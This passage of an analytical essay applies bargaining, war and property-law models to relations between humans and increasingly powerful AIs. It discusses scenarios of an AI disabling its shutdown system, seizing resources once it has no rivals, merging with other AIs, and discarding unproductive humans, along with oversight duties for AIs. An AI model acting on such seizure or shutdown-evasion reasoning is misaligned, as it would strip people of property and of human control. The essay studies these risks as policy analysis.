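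Better information doesn't always prevent this kind of war. Powell describes how Britain made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure what would satisfy Hitler, then became more willing to fight as it learned more. Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities more carefully, which would reduce disagreement about who would win. But a reliable forecast of a large jump in capabilities could also persuade people to attack before it happened. Goldstein also proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, which would limit the size of the jump.

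A preventive attack may not stop the other side's rise. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. Destroying one company's most advanced AI might similarly fail to stop its competitors from developing theirs.

### Losing slowly without a war

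In Powell's example, the rising side's chance of winning a war could also go from 50% to 95% one point at a time. To keep the peace, the rising side would at first have to give its opponent about 53% of each period's income. That share would fall to about 14% by the last step, and to 4.5% once the odds stopped changing. The opponent would accept this decline without going to war, because at every step it would do as well by accepting as by fighting.

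Britain accepted a milder loss of this kind in the Americas. Under a treaty of 1850, neither Britain nor the United States could have exclusive control of a canal across Central America. By 1901 the United States was much stronger and wanted better terms, and Britain signed a new treaty that let the United States build and control a canal alone. The two countries did not go to war over the change.

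Goldstein cites a 1996 paper by Fearon as a reason to think that gradual shifts in power are safer than sudden ones. In Fearon's model, control of territory affects the chance of winning a war, so each concession leads to further demands. The two sides still never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. If a concession causes a sudden jump in power, however small, very patient sides may fight. Powell traces this result to Fearon's assumption that war has a fixed cost, which very patient sides treat as trivial compared with an endless stream of future income. If war instead destroys 10% of all future income, only a jump of about 11 percentage points or more in the chance of winning is sure to cause a war between very patient sides.

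AI progress could bring jumps of that size. Researchers have found that language models make fewer errors, fairly predictably, as developers add data and computing power. But Goldstein notes that some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and that AIs that improve AIs could speed up their own progress. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, however, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden gains come from how researchers score the tests. For example, a model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit sum right scores zero if only perfect answers count.

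Wars can also have all-or-nothing outcomes. An AI that steadily improves at hacking may have almost no chance of winning until it can disable the system that would shut it down, after which it may have a good chance.

### Promises that nobody will be able to enforce

The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain easily and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. If a factory's smoke does more harm to its neighbours than stopping it would cost, the neighbours could pay the factory to stop. *Why Not A Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2002) argues that this kind of bargaining fails in politics because no outside agency is strong enough to hold those in power to their promises.

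Suppose an AI wants computing power that is worth 20 to it and 10 to its human owners. In return, it offers to leave human property alone forever. If humans could rely on this promise, they would accept and both sides would gain. But if the computers help the AI become stronger than every court and government, nobody will be able to enforce the promise, so the AI has nothing to offer in return. A court could have solved the similar problem of the AI that wanted a chip plant by making that AI pay. Here, a court could enforce the promise only if it remained stronger than the AI after the deal had made the AI stronger.

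When Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency in 1990, he had more than a promise to protect him, because he stayed on as head of the army for eight years. He then became a senator for life, with immunity from prosecution. Chile's Supreme Court stripped him of this immunity in 2000, when he no longer commanded any soldiers. He died in 2006 without a conviction, so the arrangement protected him fairly well, but his legal protection weakened after he lost the power behind it. Humans who gave AIs more power might also want to keep something that could back up their rights, such as control over chip production.

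*The Political Coase Theorem* describes a laboratory experiment in which people reached better outcomes overall when they had more ways to commit. This held even when only some players could commit, and even when committing required redistributing political power. However, the rules of a laboratory game can make commitments binding, and a dominant AI could change the rules it operates under.

### Granting rights early

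Acemoglu's problem also affects promises from humans to AIs, because humans are now in the stronger position. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights early would make human promises more believable. They want AIs to have private law rights, preferably as soon as AIs can benefit from them, and at the latest when the first AI becomes moderately powerful. Humans could force a weak AI to work only for them and keep everything it produced, so trading with it and giving up part of those gains would show that they meant to cooperate.

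Humans' choice to trade is a weaker signal if forced labour would be less productive anyway, because they then give up little. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but answer that the choice would still show that humans see more value in cooperation.

Their answer to the worry that rights would be difficult to take back creates a harder problem. They argue that if AIs tried and failed to disempower humans, people would unite against sharing the world with AIs, and the AIs' rights would be unlikely to stop them. This makes granting rights early less risky for humans, but also makes those rights less valuable to AIs. A law-abiding AI could lose its rights because of what another AI did, so it might not want to depend on them.

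### Whether rights would pay for the shift

Rights could also make an AI more powerful by letting it earn money and buy chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein say that rights increase the danger only if three conditions all hold. The AI must start with moderate power, it must be able to use its rights to become much stronger, and it must end up so strong that it would neither fear a war nor gain from trade. They argue that without rights, such an AI would attack almost immediately, so in the worst case rights only delay the war.

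However, the delay could leave humans much worse off. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a war with even odds that destroys 20% of all resources, humans expect to get 40% by fighting early. Suppose lasting peace would leave humans with 50%, but a later war against a much stronger AI would leave them with nothing. Granting rights is then better than fighting early only if peace has more than an 80% chance of lasting. If trade made peace worth 80% of today's resources to humans, that threshold would fall to 50%. The case for rights therefore depends heavily on how much humans would gain from trade and how likely the AI is to stop needing humans.

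Salib and Goldstein would try to prevent this by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving their own capabilities without human oversight, or from investing in weapons and political influence. AIs might have to record how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped an AI become ungovernable, not on the harm it had already done. But as with A-corps, no penalty can take more than the AI owns, and the state would have to collect it before the AI grew strong enough to refuse.

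Disclosure may be as important as the ban itself. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that a state that can see a rival arming can usually deter it by threatening a preventive war. If the state can't see, the rival may arm in secret, or the state may attack a rival that isn't arming. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States government said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but investigators later found that it wasn't. An AI that couldn't prove it was obeying the ban might face a similar attack.

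Restrictions could cause conflict. Goldstein expects AIs and humans to disagree over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether humans may switch them off. Compromise is difficult because any concession on these points changes who would win a later conflict. The restrictions also apply to the AIs, but much of the shift in power may come from companies training stronger ones, so a cap on capabilities would have to bind the companies too.

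Salib and Goldstein also suggest that humans keep pace by improving their defences and developing skills that AIs still want to pay for. But Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring a threat forever would cost more than trying to remove it. Suppose two sides split an income of 1 equally each period, but each has to spend 0.1 on weapons. Peace is then worth 0.4 a period to each side. A war at even odds that permanently destroyed 10% of the income would be worth an average of 0.45 a period, if the winner took the rest and never had to arm again.

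### How fast the balance might move

Guive says the usefulness of AI property rights depends on how quickly AIs overtake humans. In the AXRP interview, he agrees with Filan that he has in mind a future in which some AIs work with humans for a few decades before AIs do nearly all the work. The AIs would earn wages, buy assets and come to depend on the property system while they still needed people. Guive doesn't think it makes sense to give property rights to a model like Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. He would reserve them for AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations.

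The main threat to this picture is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Guive uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AIs do all the research, doubling software efficiency lets them do twice as much of it, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months. If r is 0.5, they take 24 and 48 months, because finding improvements gets harder faster than the AIs get better at it. Progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1.

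Guive cites estimates of r of 2.5 to 5 for semiconductors and below 1 for soybean yields, and thinks there is about a 50% chance that r has recently been above 1 in AI. But recent AI progress also relied on more chips and new data. In an explosion there would be no time to build many more chips, and AIs would have to produce all their own data, which could teach them more about chess but not about geography. For these reasons, Guive puts the chance of an explosion at only 5% to 10%.

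Guive also expects AIs to need people for some time because their skills are so uneven. In January 2026 he wrote that the most advanced AIs were already far better at competitive programming than almost all employees of leading technology companies, but couldn't yet fully replace even junior developers and struggled to book flights. He therefore doesn't expect a single moment when AIs go from too primitive to take part in the human economy to too advanced to gain from it.

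Uneven skills make a period of humans and AIs working together likely, but it could be much shorter than a few decades if AIs close the remaining gaps quickly. An AI also doesn't need every human skill to become dangerous. One that still couldn't book a flight might be good enough at hacking to change the odds in a conflict.

Progress could also be too fast for the law without an intelligence explosion. In Powell's model, a period is the time the two sides need to agree on new terms. If a legislature takes two years to change the rights and duties of AIs, the relevant jump is two years of progress. An AI whose chance of winning rose by half a point a month would gain 12 points in that time, well over the 7-point limit in the first version of the example. If the government could revise the terms every six months, each jump would be only 3 points.

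## What law is worth to an agent with no rivals

An AI whose power grew faster than others could respond might become able to defeat any coalition with almost no losses. In the formula for the value of seizure, its chance of success p would be close to 1, while the cost of fighting F and the expected punishment P would be close to zero. Seizure would then be worth about S − T, the value of the prize minus the value of the trade that the seizure ends. In the data centre example, the machines would survive intact, so taking them would be worth 100 − 15, or 85, compared with 40 from renting.

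| Reason to keep to the law | What is left of it without rivals |
|---|---|
| Force is expensive and risky | Nothing |
| Other strong agents punish theft | Nothing |
| The robber might be the next victim | Nothing, unless the agent expects a stronger successor |
| Seizure ends trade | Something, if others supply what the agent can't get more cheaply by force |
| Being bound makes promises believable | The agent would still gain from being believed, but nobody could hold it to its word |

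Rulers have gained credit by accepting limits on their power, but no parliament or court could limit an agent able to overrule them all. Such an agent could still pay in advance, as the caravans did in villages they could have plundered.

### Having no rivals and having no needs

Salib and Goldstein concede that humans and AIs could not cooperate at the limit of AI power, where an AI could attack without losing anything and would gain nothing from trade. But they think this limit is far off. To have no reason to trade, an AI would need to have as much time, energy and computing power as it could ever use. They also expect more powerful AIs to face fewer shortages, and so to be less likely to lack something people need to live.

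However, an agent could have no rivals long before it had everything it wanted. An AI that could defeat every army might still have too few chips. It would then have a reason to use human labour, but only the risk of losing that labour would deter it from taking human property. Salib and Goldstein give good reasons to think that omnipotence is far off, but those reasons are less reassuring about an AI that merely can't lose a war.

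### An economy without property

Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. They often defend markets by arguing that trade leads to efficient outcomes under certain conditions. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) showed in *Equilibrium in the Jungle* that an economy run entirely by force can also be efficient.

In their model, everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one. The economy is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything they could take. Suppose three agents want somewhere to live, and there are houses on a hill, by a lake and beside a road. All three agents like the hill house best, so the strongest takes it. The other two prefer the road house to the lake house, so the second strongest takes it and the weakest gets the lake house.

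The weakest would swap with either of the others, but neither would agree. The same reasoning works for any number of houses, as long as nobody likes two houses equally. In any rearrangement, the strongest agent who has to move ends up worse off, because it already had its favourite among the houses that nobody stronger was holding.

Richter and Rubinstein (2024) point out in *No Prices No Games!* that agents in the jungle hold things without owning them. If the law had protected the weakest agent's ownership of the hill house, that outcome would also have been efficient. Efficiency is therefore no reason for a dominant agent to prefer law to force, and it doesn't measure how much the weak get to keep.

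The result depends on several assumptions:

- Taking something costs nothing and always works.
- Weaker agents can't join forces.
- Each agent can consume only a limited amount.
- The goods already exist, so nobody has to produce them.
- Agents care only about what they hold themselves.

An agent with no rivals would make the first two assumptions nearly true. The limit on consumption matters most to everyone else. If there are 100 units of energy and the strongest agent can use only 60, the others share the remaining 40. If it always wants more, as an AI searching for prime numbers would, they get nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein accept that without this limit the strongest agent takes everything.

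Without the last assumption, the jungle may never reach a stable arrangement. In an example from Richter and Rubinstein, three houses stand in a circle. The strongest agent wants the next house clockwise from the second strongest, and the second strongest wants the next house clockwise from the strongest. In every arrangement, the weakest agent occupies a house that one of the other two wants, so there is always someone who will force the weakest to move.

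Piccione and Rubinstein also present a version with production, in which an efficient equilibrium still exists under certain conditions. But Piccione warns that the strongest agent may choose wasteful methods. If it can bake its bread equally well with gas or wood and doesn't care about anyone else, it may burn the wood that the second agent needed for a roof. This version also lets stronger agents rearrange everyone's work, so it doesn't account for a farmer who stops planting because he expects to lose the crop. Rubinstein wanted to show students how many assumptions lie behind the usual praise of markets, and he says he isn't recommending the jungle.

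In *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017) later found that slightly weaker assumptions about preferences and consumption allow other equilibria, some of them inefficient, which makes the efficiency result look more fragile.

In Houba and Luttens's (2025) *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, two agents trade after the stronger one has used force. The stronger agent can impose some divisions of the goods, but property rights protect other divisions. Both agents can usually still gain from trade afterward, so the stronger one can threaten coercion to get better terms. Property law therefore has a role even between unequal agents, but only because the stronger one can't impose every division; if it could, it would take everything.

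### The bandit who settles down

The jungle model assumes a fixed stock of goods, so it leaves out a strong agent's best reason to hold back, which is that people produce more when they can keep some of what they make. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compares roving bandits, who rob a village and move on, with a stationary bandit, who stays. Roving bandits take everything they can find, so villagers produce little. A stationary bandit can earn more by taking a fixed share of each harvest and keeping other thieves away. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but also used his army against bandits. Most people in his territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits.

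Suppose people produce 100 units when there is no tax, and their output falls to 100(1 − t) when the ruler takes a share t. The ruler's revenue is t × 100(1 − t).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | What subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A selfish ruler chooses a 50% tax rate. It also has reason to punish murder and theft, build roads and enforce contracts between its subjects, because it gets half of any extra output. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

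The ruler therefore upholds property law among its subjects without being bound by it. A farmer can sue a neighbour for stealing his cow, but not the ruler for raising the tax. Olson adds that the farmer's property is safer if the ruler expects to stay in power. If a mill worth 100 yields 10 a year in tax, and we ignore discounting, a ruler who expects to last only five years gains by confiscating it, while one who expects to last 20 does better by continuing to tax it. An AI that expected to run for centuries might have more reason than any king to leave property in its subjects' hands.

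Patience doesn't always make rulers less predatory, though. In *When is a State Predatory?*, Robinson (1999) argues that public investment can make a country richer but also help people outside the ruling group to challenge it. He concludes that rulers who care more about the future may therefore be more predatory, because they have more to lose from a successful challenge. This objection applies mainly to rulers who still fear being overthrown, so an agent that nobody could ever challenge would not have this reason to keep its subjects poor.

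A ruler who also earns a living in the economy has more reason to keep taxes low. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a majority that earns enough of its society's market income will redistribute nothing to itself. In the example above, suppose a ruling group earns a share s of all market income and keeps all the tax. Its total income is

100(1 − t) × [t + s(1 − t)]

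The best tax rate for the group is (1 − 2s)/(2(1 − s)), where s is the group's share of market income and is no more than a half. The rate is 50% if the group earns nothing in the market, 25% if it earns a third of market income, and zero if it earns half.

A ruling group's stake in the economy protects outsiders only if the rulers can't treat them differently. AIs that both ruled and did most of the work would have reason to keep taxes low if everyone paid the same rate, which is the assumption behind the calculation. If they could tax humans separately, the damage to human output wouldn't reduce the AIs' own earnings, and their best rate for humans would go back up to 50%.

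### When the ruler no longer needs subjects

A stationary bandit spares his subjects because they produce things he can tax. Suppose the ruler acquires machines that could produce 40 units with the villagers' land and energy. Taxing the villagers brings in at most 25, so the ruler would gain at least 15 by removing them. If the machines could produce only 20 with the same resources, the ruler would do better to leave the villagers there and tax them. The machines' output elsewhere doesn't affect this comparison, though a rich ruler may care less about an extra 15 units.

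Olson thought hunter-gatherers seldom kept slaves because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. Being unproductive can therefore protect people from forced labour, but it doesn't stop someone with a better use for their land from taking it.

The closest existing example is rentier states, which get most of their income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that governments will have less reason to invest in people if AIs come to produce most of the tax revenue. It adds that AIs could also take over the work of security forces and legal systems, which states depend on citizens to staff. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, similarly said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that law, elections and the threat of strikes could formally remain but lose most of their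 effect once powerful people no longer need other humans to carry out their projects.

The record of rentier states is more mixed than this suggests. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the government pays for citizens' schooling and health care. But Gulf monarchs have also had reason to fear unrest, and they announced large increases in public spending during the Arab uprisings of 2011. An agent that no uprising could threaten would not need to buy anyone's loyalty.

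### Property rules inside a single agent

Even an agent that needed nobody else would have to organise its own work. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts. Inside a firm, a manager can instead tell people what to do.

A dominant AI could direct its own copies, but it would still want rules about which copy could use which machine, so that two copies didn't plan different jobs for the same machine. It might also limit each copy's spending, in case one developed a fault. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge of A-corps to audit their subordinates and test new ones before trusting them. These rules resemble property law, but the dominant AI could change them whenever it liked, and they wouldn't protect anyone except the AI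 and its copies.

Competition should drive badly run A-corps out of business, but an agent with no competitors could go on wasting resources for much longer.

Prices might be harder to replace. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices sum up information no single planner has. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it without having to know why. Salib and Goldstein suggest that even perfectly benevolent AIs would benefit from using prices to decide where scarce resources could help people most.

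An agent that wants to help humans has a good reason to let them own and trade things, since their choices would reveal what they wanted. An agent indifferent to them would have much less use for that information. It could get prices without giving anyone secure property by letting its copies bid for computing time with budgets it could cancel at any moment.

The agent might also want to bind its successors, such as upgraded versions of itself. Olson explains that absolute rulers find this difficult because any group strong enough to impose its choice of the next ruler could also remove the present one, so an absolute ruler can't allow such a group to exist. When the Mongol ruler Möngke died in 1259, no outside power could match his empire, but two of his brothers fought a civil war over the succession. The empire later broke into separate states.

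An AI could try to give its successors its own goals, which would work better than a court if it succeeded. If it didn't trust its own design, it might create a court strong enough to control every later version. The court could protect humans too if it enforced all existing property rights, but the AI could just as easily write rules that covered only its successors. Once the court was strong enough to enforce the rules, the AI would no longer be all-powerful.

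The agent could never be certain that it had no rivals. Another AI might be hiding, or a government might have a secret weapon. Suppose the agent thinks that if it robbed humans, there is a 2% chance that a stronger agent would punish it by taking everything it has. If humans own 1% of all wealth and the agent owns the rest, robbing them would reduce its expected share from 99% to 98%. If humans own 10%, robbing them would raise its expected share from 90% to 98%. So doubt about rivals could protect humans if they owned very little.

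But a hidden rival might not care about humans at all, and the agent might decide to seize more resources now to defend itself later. Doubt about whether rivals exist protects outsiders only if the agent thinks a rival is more likely to punish robbery than to attack an agent that has held back.

### How an agent might come to have no rivals

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, suggest that a breakthrough could put one AI so far ahead that it gains control of the world. They also suggest that several AIs might build a joint successor that pursues a combination of their goals, or merge their minds to avoid the losses from competing. They count any number of copies as a single AI if the copies don't seriously compete with one another. They say it is hard to judge whether one AI will end up dominant.

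An AI system could get ahead by copying itself. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce because copies could quickly outnumber humans. If the copies worked together, private law rights might no longer give them enough reason to cooperate with people.

A merger is attractive for much the same reason as any other settlement that avoids a war. Suppose one AI wants to find prime numbers and another wants to make paperclips. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, so by fighting it can expect 48% of the original resources, and the second can expect 32%. Both would do better with a joint successor that spent 60% of everything on primes and 40% on paperclips. If the successor kept to these shares permanently, neither AI would need to worry that the other would grow stronger and demand more.

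Humans would get a share of such a deal only if they had something to bargain with when the AIs made it. Afterwards, they would no longer have a rival AI to turn to.

The possibility of merging also weakens a protection the coalition model seemed to offer. The AIs with strengths of 100, 110 and 120 were all safe only because no pair could make a binding promise. If the AIs with 100 and 110 could merge permanently, they could expel the third without either fearing the other. The third would have good reason to offer one of them a better deal first, so it's hard to predict who would merge with whom. All three might merge to avoid being left out.

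### Why rivalry might last

A hidden flaw in a joint successor would be as dangerous as one in a joint enforcer, so AIs might hesitate to merge. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib argues that an AI on its own may also hesitate to build a more capable version of itself, because the new version might not share its goals. This caution would slow down the most advanced AI only if that AI valued its long-term goals above staying ahead. Even then, human developers might keep improving it.

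A lead doesn't always turn into dominance either. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and it didn't go to war to stop the Soviets from getting one. It had few bombs at first, and even a successful war would have been terrible, so we can learn little from this case about an AI that could win with few losses. Salib and Goldstein hope that humans and AIs will eventually be like two superpowers, each too strong for the other to attack.

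Even lasting rivalry might not give humans the protection of law. Olson thought democracy and secure property rights tend to emerge when several groups share a territory and none can defeat the rest, as in England after its civil wars. But if the groups can separate, each leader may become the autocrat of a smaller territory instead.

Rival AIs could divide the world in the same way, with each controlling its own power stations, factories and robots. They might respect each other's borders and trade under strict rules. The people inside each territory would still face an agent they couldn't resist, and the other AIs might have no reason to interfere.
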